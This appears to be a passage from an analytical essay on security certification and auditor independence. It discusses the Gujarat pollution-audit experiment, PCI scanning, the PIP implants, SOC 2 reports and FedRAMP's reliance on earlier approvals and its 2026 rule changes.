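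Conditions may also lead to real improvements. Microsoft has responded to outside pressure. According to Schmitt and Wyden, it promised customers better security logs at no extra charge after the 2023 breach. Joyce (2024), a member of the panel, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he has seen "significant effort" by the company to improve its basic security. But both followed a public scandal, so they are weak evidence that conditions attached to an approval would work as well. A condition gives the certifier leverage only if the producer expects to lose the approval for ignoring it. That threat can weaken over time, because agencies keep building on an approved product and it becomes harder to leave.

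## Independence: who chooses and pays the assessor

Most certifiers base their decisions on findings written by someone else, usually an assessor whom the producer chose and pays. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires its auditor directly. The conflict of interest is obvious, but its effect on the findings is harder to establish, and few researchers have measured it.

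### Four kinds of independence

People call assessors "independent" in at least four senses, and an assessor can be independent in one sense but not the others.

The simplest form of independence is separate ownership, where neither the producer nor the assessor owns the other. This is easy to check, but it matters less than one might expect. Huawei owned the Banbury centre that examined its equipment, yet the oversight board's published reports were severe.

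Independence of income means the assessor earns the same whatever it concludes. A flat fee only partly achieves this, because an assessor that charges $500,000 whether the client passes or fails may still lose next year's contract if it fails the client.

An assessor may also lack control over what it examines. A Common Criteria laboratory evaluates only what the vendor's security target covers, so even a laboratory with no financial stake could report accurately on the wrong part of the product.

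Finally, an assessor may or may not need the producer's consent to tell relying parties what it found. If Coalfire and Kratos did tell FedRAMP privately about doubts that they left out of their reports on GCC High, they either were not free to publish those doubts or chose not to.

### When strictness pays

Suppose an assessor finds a good reason to fail a client's product. If it reports the problem, it loses business worth *B*. If it passes the product, there is a probability *p* that somebody exposes the pass as unjustified, which would cost the assessor *L* in penalties and lost clients. An assessor that cares only about money reports the problem if *p* × *L* is greater than *B*.

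Suppose the account is worth $500,000, exposure would cost $10 million, and the chance of exposure is 2%. The expected loss from leniency is $200,000, so the assessor does better by passing the product. This holds until the chance of exposure reaches 5%, the break-even point. Now suppose the certifier has a second examiner back-check one report in five, and back-checkers recognize an unjustified pass 40% of the time. That adds about 8 percentage points to the chance of exposure, bringing it to about 10%. The expected loss rises to about $1 million, and the assessor does better by being strict.

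A certifier could instead reduce *B*. If it assigns assessors by lottery and fixes their fees, an assessor loses no business by writing an unfavourable report, and even a 2% chance of exposure is enough to deter leniency. Raising *L* has limits, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. For a firm worth $1 million, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 50% to deter leniency.

Leniency is safer for an assessor when nobody can establish whether a product is secure, because it is hard to prove that the assessor should have failed it. A back-check can still help by showing whether the assessor had the evidence it claimed to have.

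The model leaves out the many assessors who would refuse to sign a false report whatever the consequences. But a producer with a bad product needs to find only one assessor who will sign. If nine in ten assessors are strict and producers can choose freely, the bad products will tend to go to the tenth.

Roland Strausz's *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005) shows that a certifier open to bribes stays honest only if it earns enough from future business to make its reputation worth protecting. Honest certification therefore requires high prices, and the market tends towards a single certifier. *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models agencies paid by the companies whose bonds they rate for risk. In their model, more competition can make ratings worse, because an issuer can collect several and publish the most favourable.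 Agencies also inflate ratings more when many investors take them at face value.

Some evidence from the ratings market supports this. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency probably had the most business at stake.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

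The best evidence on changing how assessors are paid comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and most hire a private firm to do it. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and send their report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

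The system already had several safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for a false report. Even so, plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. For most plants, that was less than taking the measurements would cost, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

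Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the board. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly put 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
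- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. Those auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

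Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the whole difference. Firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). This result is less certain than the one about reporting because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's later summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, gives a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which is more than the original results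 support for air.

Few additional readings came within the legal limit. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the board was most likely to punish them if their pollution was accurately reported. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the share was below 10%.

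The experiment does not show which of the four parts a certifier should copy, because the researchers had too few plants to test each one separately and introduced them as a package. They also thought the parts would depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

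Paying for accuracy may have had an effect of its own. Pollution readings in the new system's audits rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But they started at the same time for everyone in the new system, so something else could have caused the rise.

Gujarat has since adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, says software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can influence them.

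Security certifiers should expect a smaller or less certain benefit than in Gujarat. A second team can repeat a pollution measurement at the same chimney in the same way, but two competent security teams may examine different parts of a product and reach different conclusions. Many of Gujarat's auditors also appear to have invented data, which left more room for improvement than in a market where assessors do the work but interpret the results generously.

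### Buying security scans for a faulty shop

Shops that take card payments online also hire their own assessors. The Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council, which Visa, Mastercard and other card companies founded, sets the security rules. Every quarter a shop pays a commercial scanning company to run an automated scan of its website, and the shop must pass the scan.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested these companies by building a working online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect. They ordered scans from six services, four of them on the Council's approved list, without saying that the shop was a test. After each scan they fixed only what the service told them to fix, then ordered another scan, to find the least they had to do to obtain a certificate.

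All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws. None detected that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption. The best service found 21 of the 29 flaws and left 7 on the site it certified. The weakest, which was not on the approved list, found 7 and left 25. Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive service, at $2,995 a year, found 17 flaws but required the researchers to fix only 10. A $495 service used the same scanning system, so the six services amount to five separate tests.

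Some of these failures probably had little to do with who was paying. For example, the services missed a flaw that let an attacker type database commands into the login form. Such flaws are hard to find from outside, and three of the four general-purpose website scanners the researchers tried also missed all of them.

Other failures look more like leniency. All six services noticed that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. The Council's guidelines call for an automatic failure in that case, but only two services required a fix. The incentive model predicts this, but the study had no comparison group of scanners paid by someone other than the shop, so it cannot show that payment was the cause. Some services may have misread the guidelines or worried about false alarms.

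Rahaman and colleagues then ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. Because banks require a scan, the researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed one, but they did not confirm it. The most common disqualifying flaw, on 63% of sites, was a missing check on code loaded from elsewhere, and only 5% had left a database exposed.

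The scanning companies also have little control over scope. The most comprehensive security self-assessment for shops has 340 questions, and an automated scan can check the answers to 31 of them. For the rest, the certificate depends largely on the shop's honesty, unless the shop is large enough to need an on-site audit.

The Council told the researchers that it keeps changing its own test sites to stop scanning companies from gaming them, and that it warns or removes companies after customers complain. But a shop that wants an easy pass is unlikely to complain about a lenient scan. Test purchases can reveal such leniency at modest cost; the researchers spent $1,198 on scans.

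### The PIP breast implants

In Europe, private companies called notified bodies decide whether many medical devices may go on sale. National governments authorize these companies, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays it to both assess and certify the device.

One of them, the German company TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. French government inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons had put PIP implants into hundreds of thousands of women around the world. A French court later convicted PIP's founder of fraud.

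In a 2017 judgment on a German patient's claim, the Court of Justice of the European Union recorded that TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV Rheinland announced every visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

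The case is weak evidence that manufacturers should not pay their assessors, though it is often cited as proof. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and a government inspector who always gave notice might have missed the fraud too. The court held that the law at the time gave a notified body no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although the body had to act if it saw evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French judges disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that it had.

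Payment may still have mattered indirectly. A notified body that made surprise visits when its competitors did not would have offered manufacturers a more expensive and less pleasant service. The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices addresses this by requiring all notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. It also forbids a manufacturer to apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, but manufacturers still choose and pay the body that assesses them.

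### The FDA's outside reviewers

The United States allows a similar arrangement for some medical devices that need clearance. Under a 1997 law, a manufacturer can hire a private reviewer accredited by the FDA instead of sending its submission directly to the agency. The manufacturer and the reviewer agree on a fee. The reviewer does the work of an FDA reviewer and recommends a decision. The FDA then has 30 days to make the decision itself.

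By law, a manufacturer may not own or control the reviewer, and the reviewer may not design, make or sell devices. Reviewers also may not review Class III devices. They still have an interest in being hired again.

In principle, the FDA's final decision is a check on every outside reviewer's recommendation. For years agency staff repeated much of the reviewers' work, which made it harder for those reviewers to be lenient but also defeated the purpose of using them. The agency later promised to stop doing so routinely. As a compromise, it could repeat a random sample of reviews in full, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings.

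It is hard to tell from clearance or recall rates alone whether outside reviewers are more lenient than the FDA's own, because manufacturers choose which group reviews their devices, and the devices that go to outside reviewers tend to be simpler. A fair test would send similar submissions to both groups and compare their recommendations.

### Delve and the SOC 2 report

Companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion on how the seller protects customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. The seller describes its system and its security controls, such as how it removes a departing employee's access, and hires a licensed accounting firm to give an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked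 over several months. Buyers often treat the report as a certificate, although strictly it is not one.

Delve, an American start-up, sells software meant to speed up this process. Two students founded it after leaving MIT in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million. In March 2026, the anonymous author DeepDelver (2026) accused the company in *Delve* of falsely convincing hundreds of customers that they met security standards. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* summarizes the accusations as producing identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and sending certification work to unaccredited firms overseas.

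A comment in the Hacker News thread *Delve removed from Y Combinator* repeats more specific allegations that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained identical text and that the auditor's conclusions were in place before customers had described their companies.

Delve denies wrongdoing. It attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc. Its founders have also blamed a coordinated malicious attack, according to an article carried by Observatorio Global UDLAP. According to the same article, DeepDelver claims to be a former customer.

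Templates could explain some of the overlap. Auditors' opinions follow standard wording, so 494 honest reports would share a good deal of text. But the reports should differ where they describe each company's system and test results, and templates would be a poor defence if the repeated text included those parts. The allegation that conclusions were written in advance is more serious, because no template requires an auditor to decide before seeing the evidence.

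MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reported in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) that the start-up investor Y Combinator had dropped Delve by April 2026. Inc. named three clients that had announced they were moving to competitors. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve said it would stay in business and offered all its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. None of these accounts reports a finding by a court or regulator, so the claims against Delve remain allegations. Investors and clients can leave because an accusation looks bad, even if it is false.

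Whatever the truth about Delve, an assessor that copies its work between SOC 2 reports is hard to catch, because companies usually show the reports only to customers and prospective customers, often under a confidentiality agreement. A buyer who reads one report cannot tell that hundreds of others use the same words. Similarly, in Gujarat, a single reading just under the limit looked innocent, and the pattern became suspicious only when somebody compared readings from many plants. A certifier that collected every SOC 2 report could compare them itself.

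### The case for letting producers choose and pay

Reputation works best at keeping assessors honest when buyers can recognize leniency and care about it. Defenders of the usual arrangement rely on this check, arguing that a certificate from a firm known for leniency would be worth little. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Auditors there still produced false reports on a large scale, because most plants wanted a pass and the board could not easily tell good reports from bad ones. The same may happen with a security certificate if a buyer needs it only to satisfy a purchasing rule.

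A more practical defence is that producers have to pay because nobody else will. A thorough assessment may benefit thousands of relying parties, but each would rather let the others pay. Governments could pay instead, but they often underfund such work, as FedRAMP's backlog showed.

This is a good argument for charging producers, but not for letting them choose the assessor or negotiate the fee. According to J-PAL, plants in Gujarat's present system pay a fixed price and have no say in who audits them. The original reforms also look affordable. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant, against benefits of $7,300.

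Random assignment also has drawbacks. An assessor may need months to learn how a large cloud service works, and reassigning assessors by lottery every year would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases. A lottery can also send a complicated product to an assessor who lacks the right skills, and it guarantees work to mediocre firms that would lose clients in an open market. A certifier could limit the lottery to qualified firms and give fewer assignments to those that do badly in back-checks, but it would need enough qualified firms.

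GSA told ProPublica that it sees no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors. Many auditors do report honestly on the clients who pay them. But Gujarat's auditors were also qualified professionals, and some of the same firms reported differently when the client no longer chose them. American cloud assessors may well have stronger professional standards and more to lose, so the Gujarat figures are weak evidence of how often they are lenient. But FedRAMP itself was worried enough to invite assessors to share their doubts in private.

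## Reliance: approvals built on other people's approvals

Each organization in GCC High's chain of approvals could truthfully say that someone else had already examined the product. An agency that adopts it today can cite FedRAMP's authorization. FedRAMP's reviewers had an earlier authorization from the Justice Department, which had an assessor's report, and the assessor had whatever Microsoft had shown it.

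Relying on earlier work is often sensible, since an agency gains little by repeating a test that a competent specialist ran last month. It becomes a problem when people accept an earlier approval instead of examining the system themselves, and later readers count every approval as a separate examination.

### What three reviews are worth

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of serious faults. If they work independently, a fault gets past all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second and third reviewers only read the first one's report, they can't find anything it left out, so 20% of faults get through, even though the file still contains three signatures.

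Most real chains fall somewhere in between, because reviewers who work separately may still depend on the same documents. Suppose 10% of faults lie in parts of the system that the provider never described, where no reviewer looks. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the other faults, so the individual miss rate is again 20%. Three such reviews together miss about 10.1% of faults, and ten would still miss about 10%. Microsoft's security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, so any number of people could have read it carefully without learning about them.

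Adding reviewers can let more faults through if each one checks less carefully because the others are there. Three independent reviewers who each miss 60% of faults will together miss 21.6%, slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

The same reasoning applies to a buyer who counts approvals. In the earlier market of 80 sound and 20 unsound products, approval by the discriminating certifier raised the odds that a product was sound from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1. A second approval from an equally good certifier would raise them to about 90 to 1 if that certifier had examined the product independently, but would leave them at 19 to 1 if it had copied the first. A buyer can therefore learn little about a service's security from a long list of agencies using it without knowing how many of them examined it themselves.

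### What GAO found in agencies' files

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) examined the files for ten systems at four agencies: the Department of Health and Human Services, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the US Agency for International Development and GSA. All ten systems ran on cloud services that had already been authorized through FedRAMP, but the agencies still had to secure their own part of each system and document how they did so.

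Every file listed which security measures were the agency's job and which were the provider's. But only one of the ten security plans fully described how the agency had carried out its share, and only three of the ten assessment reports summarized the results for all the measures GAO selected. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, left out the test results for 17 measures on one of its own systems.

Agencies had written a letter authorizing the cloud service for only five of the ten systems, and had sent the letter to FedRAMP for only three. FedRAMP uses these letters to track which agencies rely on a service. GAO warned that without them, FedRAMP might be slow to tell agencies that a provider had lost its authorization or suffered a security incident.

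EPA rejected one of GAO's findings, arguing that a FedRAMP-certified assessor had fully documented the test results. GAO replied that an important security measure had previously failed, and that none of the documents EPA supplied summarized how the agency had tested the repair. EPA was citing the assessor's work, which may have been excellent, to answer a question about EPA's own testing.

Ten systems cannot represent the whole government, and a missing summary does not prove that nobody ran the test. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention complained that GAO had looked too narrowly at paperwork. GAO did not examine whether FedRAMP had been right to approve the underlying cloud services, so ProPublica's statement that FedRAMP authorized many packages with missing details needs other evidence.

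A survey that GAO sent to agencies in June 2018 suggests why they rely on others and why some hesitate to. Of the 23 agencies that answered the question, 22 called the outside assessments beneficial, and officials said trusted assessors made agencies' own reviews easier. But officials also told GAO that the quality of approved packages varied, and that inconsistencies had forced some agencies to do extra work. They thought FedRAMP's joint board, which has since closed, reviewed products in more detail than individual agencies did.

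### The presumption of adequacy

Congress wrote this reliance into law in December 2022, in the FedRAMP Authorization Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, the security assessment in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate" when an agency decides whether to authorize the service. Agencies still have a legal duty to protect their information, and an agency head may find a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond FedRAMP's.

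The law presumes that the assessment is adequate, not that the product is secure. Under this presumption, an agency can accept a package without explaining why, but it must document its reasons if it finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient."

The White House memorandum of July 2024 (M-24-15), as reproduced by FedRAMP, limits the presumption to providers that keep meeting FedRAMP's continuing requirements. It also applies the presumption when one cloud service forms part of another. A company that builds its software on an approved cloud can therefore rely on that cloud's assessment, and agencies can in turn rely on the company's.

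On a plain reading of the statute, agencies had to presume from December 26, 2024 that the assessment of GCC High was adequate, even though FedRAMP had warned them of unknown risks in its own cover report. An agency could have cited that report as grounds for rejecting the package, but it would then have had to get the missing evidence from Microsoft.

The presumption is reasonable if the certifier has examined the product properly, and M-24-15 makes FedRAMP's director responsible for ensuring that authorizations can support the presumption. The provision expires on December 23, 2027 unless Congress extends it.

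### The Consolidated Rules for 2026

In March 2025, GSA announced an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), its aims include cutting approval times by up to half through automation and more reuse of security packages. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the resulting Consolidated Rules in June 2026. The rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027. In June 2027, FedRAMP will stop accepting new applications under Rev5, its older method based on a long catalogue of NIST security controls.

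The rules replace the old low, moderate and high levels with four classes, A to D, each more demanding than the last. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, a law firm's summary, says that providers will largely define and justify their own security methods instead of following precise instructions. Under 20x, they must show that those methods achieve a set of outcomes called Key Security Indicators, such as restricting network traffic and logging changes to the system. Much of the evidence is supposed to come from software that repeatedly checks the live service. The rules that FedRAMP (2026) published for providers set different minimums for each class:

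| Class | FedRAMP independent assessment in the three months before applying | Automated checks per Key Security Indicator under 20x |
|---|---|---|
| A | Optional | Optional |
| B | Required | At least one recommended |
| C | Required | At least two required |
| D | Required | At least four required |

*FedRAMP Compliance 2026*, the consultancy Elevate Consult's account of an official notice, says that FedRAMP's classes reflect the scope and depth of the assessment materials, not overall security quality. A higher class therefore does not necessarily mean a more secure product.

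Class A relies most heavily on other people's approvals. To qualify, a provider must have completed one of several outside processes in the past 12 months, such as obtaining a SOC 2 Type II report. The accounting firm that writes this report works for the provider, and buyers have trouble spotting a poor report. The provider must also hand over the full report and explain how it addresses seven Key Security Indicators and a list of other rules. FedRAMP warns applicants that just writing "see SOC 2 report" is "not particularly helpful".

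An accountant's opinion can help a service obtain a FedRAMP Certification, which an agency can then cite in its own authorization. To limit the risk, the rules advise agencies not to authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless its provider is actively seeking a higher class. The advice isn't binding, and a provider can meet its condition by staying in the queue for a higher class, even though GCC High spread through the government while it was in a queue.

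### What assessors now have to do

The new rules for assessors are meant to stop the habit of reviewing documents about a product instead of the product itself. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to check that the provider has put its documented security measures in place and that they work. Assessors must examine the measures at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just read documents or look at screenshots. If they follow this rule, the later links in the chain will at least rest on direct observation.

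When FedRAMP itself carries out the official assessment, a route called Program Certification, assessors "no longer make overall recommendations". They give the provider a summary of their findings, including failures and disputes, and the provider puts it in the package. The assessors must then check that the provider has not inappropriately altered the summary. FedRAMP says that under the older route, where an agency sponsors the product, agencies still rely on assessors for complete recommendations in most cases.

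Dropping the recommendation keeps assessors from making one that contradicts their own findings. A former reviewer claimed that GCC High's assessors did this, recommending the product while privately doubting that they could assess it properly. In its guidance, FedRAMP also asks for summaries that show where a security measure "failed, lacked support, or remained disputed", which gives assessors a place to record an undetermined result. But readers now have to work out what a long list of separate findings means for the product as a whole.

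FedRAMP has also told assessors to stop enforcing "ghost rules". If they cannot point to a written requirement on its website, "the requirement does not exist". This instruction addresses Microsoft's complaint that nobody had written down a standard for its diagrams, and it protects providers from arbitrary demands. It could also discourage assessors from investigating a suspected problem that the rule writers had not foreseen.

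### Who decides whether a service is secure enough?

M-24-15 called for FedRAMP to be an expert programme that "must be capable of conducting rigorous reviews". In a 2026 statement to ProPublica, GSA described FedRAMP's job more narrowly, as making sure agencies have the information they need to judge for themselves whether a service is secure enough.

The change had begun by December 2024. By then, according to FedRAMP (2025), clearing the backlog had become its overriding priority. Its board let the final review focus on giving agencies the information they needed, "instead of FedRAMP trying to eliminate all risk". FedRAMP authorized GCC High that same month, which suggests but does not prove that the new approach helped.

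GSA's position is partly right. Whether a service is secure enough depends on its use, and a service that is adequate for public web pages may be unsuitable for court records. No central office can make that decision for every agency. But whether the service encrypts email along its whole route has the same factual answer for everyone. An expert programme can check this once and leave each agency to decide how much it matters.

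GCC High also fell short of GSA's more modest standard, which was that the information should support informed decisions about risk. FedRAMP's second review team had found Microsoft's documentation too poor for that.

GSA says the judgment belongs to each agency's authorizing official. But FedRAMP's (2026) final rules for agencies make it harder for an official with doubts to investigate. An agency may not require more information or materials than FedRAMP does unless its head, or a delegate, determines that there is a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Officials may still request clarification and ask general questions about the package.

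The draft that FedRAMP (2026) published in May barred agencies from adding "security requirements". That was closer to the statute, whose exception for demonstrable need concerns additional security requirements. The final wording instead restricts requests for evidence, so an official who only wants to know whether a service is secure may need senior approval to demand a missing document. FedRAMP also weakened agencies' duty to read providers' continuing reports, changing the draft's "must" to "should".

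Under Program Certification, the assessor reports findings without an overall recommendation, FedRAMP checks that the information is sufficient, and the agency starts by presuming that the assessment is adequate. So everyone can follow the rules without anyone judging the security of the whole service. A well-staffed agency can still make that judgment from the package, but ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to do so.

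FedRAMP is short of staff too. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported that FedRAMP's budget had fallen from $22 million to $11 million, with $10 million allocated for fiscal 2026. The program had lost about 50 people that year and had 28 employees, up from a low of 20 in July. The first GCC High review took 480 hours without getting past one service. If all 28 employees spent 1,800 hours a year solely on reviews, they could complete 105 of that length.

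FedRAMP has tried to rebuild its expertise. MeriTalk reports that it plans to hire 15 people for two-year terms and opened applications for the first four, all lead cloud security engineers, in May 2026, but that by July its director, Pete Waterman, was reporting "glitches in the hiring process".

### The case for reusing reviews

If every agency reviewed every service, most would repeat the same work, and small agencies would do it without specialists. In GAO's 2018 survey, 21 agencies said using the joint board's authorizations saved them time and effort. Among cloud providers, 36 of 47 called the resources needed to meet FedRAMP's requirements a major or moderate challenge. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that cost estimates varied widely and actual costs were unclear, so the total saving from reuse is hard to estimate.

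A slow programme also leads agencies to bypass it. In the same survey, 15 of 24 agencies admitted using a total of 247 cloud services that had not gone through FedRAMP. One official said an agency had issued its own authorization because the provider was taking so long to get through the process. A strict review does not protect agencies that have already bought other services FedRAMP never examined.

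Reuse also need not expose more agencies to a given fault on average. Suppose 50 agencies use a service, and any one review has a 20% chance of missing a particular fault. If each agency does its own review, about 10 will miss it. If all 50 share a single review, there is a 20% chance that they all miss it, so the average number is still 10.

If agencies review a system separately, at least one will almost certainly find the fault and can warn the others. The law's requirement that agencies document deficient packages could help spread those warnings, but only if some agencies still do their own reviews. Fifty reviews are expensive, though. If the government instead put ten reviews' worth of effort into one, and this cut the chance of a miss to 5%, the average number of exposed agencies would fall to 2.5 at a fifth of the cost.

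This is the best argument for reuse, but it depends on spending some of the savings on the shared review, and FedRAMP's budget has fallen.

Supporters of 20x hope that automation will make up for some of this. A live feed can reveal within a day that a provider has switched off a safeguard, which might not appear in an annual report for months. The old packages also required manual work. GAO found in 2019 that agencies were monitoring cloud services through copy-protected PDFs, Word files and spreadsheets, which their security software could not readily use, so staff had to open the files by hand and confirm that they had the latest version.

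But the provider decides how to build the automated checks, and software can only check the parts of a system it is connected to. A feed could confirm every hour that encryption is on at each server on the provider's list and still miss a server the provider forgot to list. For GCC High, FedRAMP's reviewers were trying to find out what route the data took in the first place.

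## Conditional approval and what happens afterwards

FedRAMP's reviewers could not vouch for the GCC High suite, but the case for approving it rested partly on their expectation that the government would keep monitoring it. A conditional approval like this lets buyers use the product immediately and requires the producer to meet certain obligations later. If nobody enforces those obligations, the approval is unconditional in practice.

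### Conditions, waivers and warning labels

A provisional approval is incomplete and stands until a further decision confirms or replaces it. FedRAMP's former board issued "provisional" authorizations because each agency still had to accept the risk for itself. A waiver excuses a product from a requirement, so the producer has nothing left to do. With a warning label, buyers learn of a weakness and must deal with it themselves. For example, when a cloud service loses its agency customers, FedRAMP adds a notice to the service's public listing that it "lacks continuous monitoring oversight from FedRAMP or any federal agency" (*What happens if a cloud service offering (CSO) loses its agency customers?*).

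A condition can also replace a time limit. Services in the FedRAMP 20x pilot had a 12-month certification window. In July 2026 FedRAMP (2026) removed this limit and told providers to show progress towards the full rules at quarterly meetings. It can still revoke the certification of a provider that makes no progress or misses later deadlines. But without an expiry date, an approval continues unless someone decides to end it.

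### What makes a condition binding

A condition needs a measurable requirement, a date, someone who checks, and a penalty the certifier would really impose. Here are two invented conditions for a cloud service with poor documentation:

| | Weak condition | Strong condition |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Keep improving the security documentation | Supply a diagram for every service, marking where the system encrypts and decrypts data |
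| Date | In a timely manner | June 30 |
| Check | The provider reports on its own progress | An assessor chosen by the certifier traces ten random data routes on the live system |
| Penalty | The certifier may reconsider the approval | No new agency may adopt the product until it passes |

A provider could hardly break the weak condition, since adding one page a year would count as improvement.

The penalty in the strong condition is mild so that the provider will believe it. In the earlier example of 50 agencies that had already installed a product, a refusal left each of them 3 worse off, or 150 in total. Revoking an approval would do the same damage, so the provider can expect the certifier not to carry out that threat. Barring new agencies does not harm existing users, and it spares each agency that stays away a loss of 2.

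Suppose meeting the condition would cost the provider $3 million, and the certifier would notice half of all failures to meet it. Losing the approval would cost the provider $100 million, but the certifier would revoke it for only one in 50 of the failures it notices. The expected loss from ignoring the condition is then $1 million (0.5 × 0.02 × $100 million), so the provider saves money by ignoring it. A freeze on new sales might cost the provider only $20 million, but if the certifier would impose it for half of the failures it notices, the expected loss is $5 million and complying is cheaper. If nobody checks whether the condition is met, the expected loss is zero however large the penalty.

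Under FedRAMP's rules on reporting security incidents, providers could face penalties for failing to report an incident, but FedRAMP had no duty to monitor their reporting, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures*. In June 2026 FedRAMP said most providers "were not properly following" the procedures. Its proposed replacement would require FedRAMP to review providers' procedures periodically and give providers three months to fix any that fall short.

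Precise requirements also have a drawback. FedRAMP argues that providers tend to treat a minimum as a maximum. If a rule requires a task every 30 days, providers aim for every 30 days, even if they do it daily for their commercial customers. FedRAMP is therefore removing most of the fixed values from its older rules and letting providers set their own, which FedRAMP and agencies can review. This may improve security at good providers, but a weak provider can choose values it is sure to meet.

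### How often FedRAMP withdraws an approval

FedRAMP's clearest recent example of enforcement concerns email. In 2025, its messages about a government emergency directive failed to reach cloud providers because of badly maintained inboxes, so it began requiring every provider to keep a working security inbox, which it tests each quarter. For the first test, in March 2026, it wrote to all 635 listed services (FedRAMP, *Testing Readiness*, 2026). In July, when failure first carried an immediate penalty, 99% responded (FedRAMP, 2026).

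The inbox rule meets all four requirements, and almost every provider responded to July's test. The penalty may not explain the high response rate, because providers had practice from two earlier tests and FedRAMP sent slow responders up to four reminders.

Ten services did not respond, even after FedRAMP asked their agency customers to help reach them. FedRAMP publicly named the services, including products from Forcepoint, Aruba Networks and CGI Federal. It said it would revoke their certifications on August 5 unless the providers sent a plan to fix the problem by August 4. FedRAMP's list of public notices up to December 1 has no title announcing that it revoked any of these certifications.

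FedRAMP does not appear to have published a total of its suspensions and revocations, so it is hard to say how often it has withdrawn an approval over poor security. Counting should become easier because, since July 2026, FedRAMP's Marketplace has shown which services are "In Remediation" and kept a log of each service's certification history. The Defense Department publishes similar information about its own approvals, and its DoD Cyber Exchange website marks an IBM government cloud as suspended.

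FedRAMP's resolve will face a harder test when new rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities become mandatory on December 7, 2026. FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification of every service that is not following them after March 7, 2027. If a widely used service misses that deadline, FedRAMP will have to choose between enforcing its rules and accommodating the agencies that depend on the product, as it had to with GCC High.

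### Plans of action and milestones

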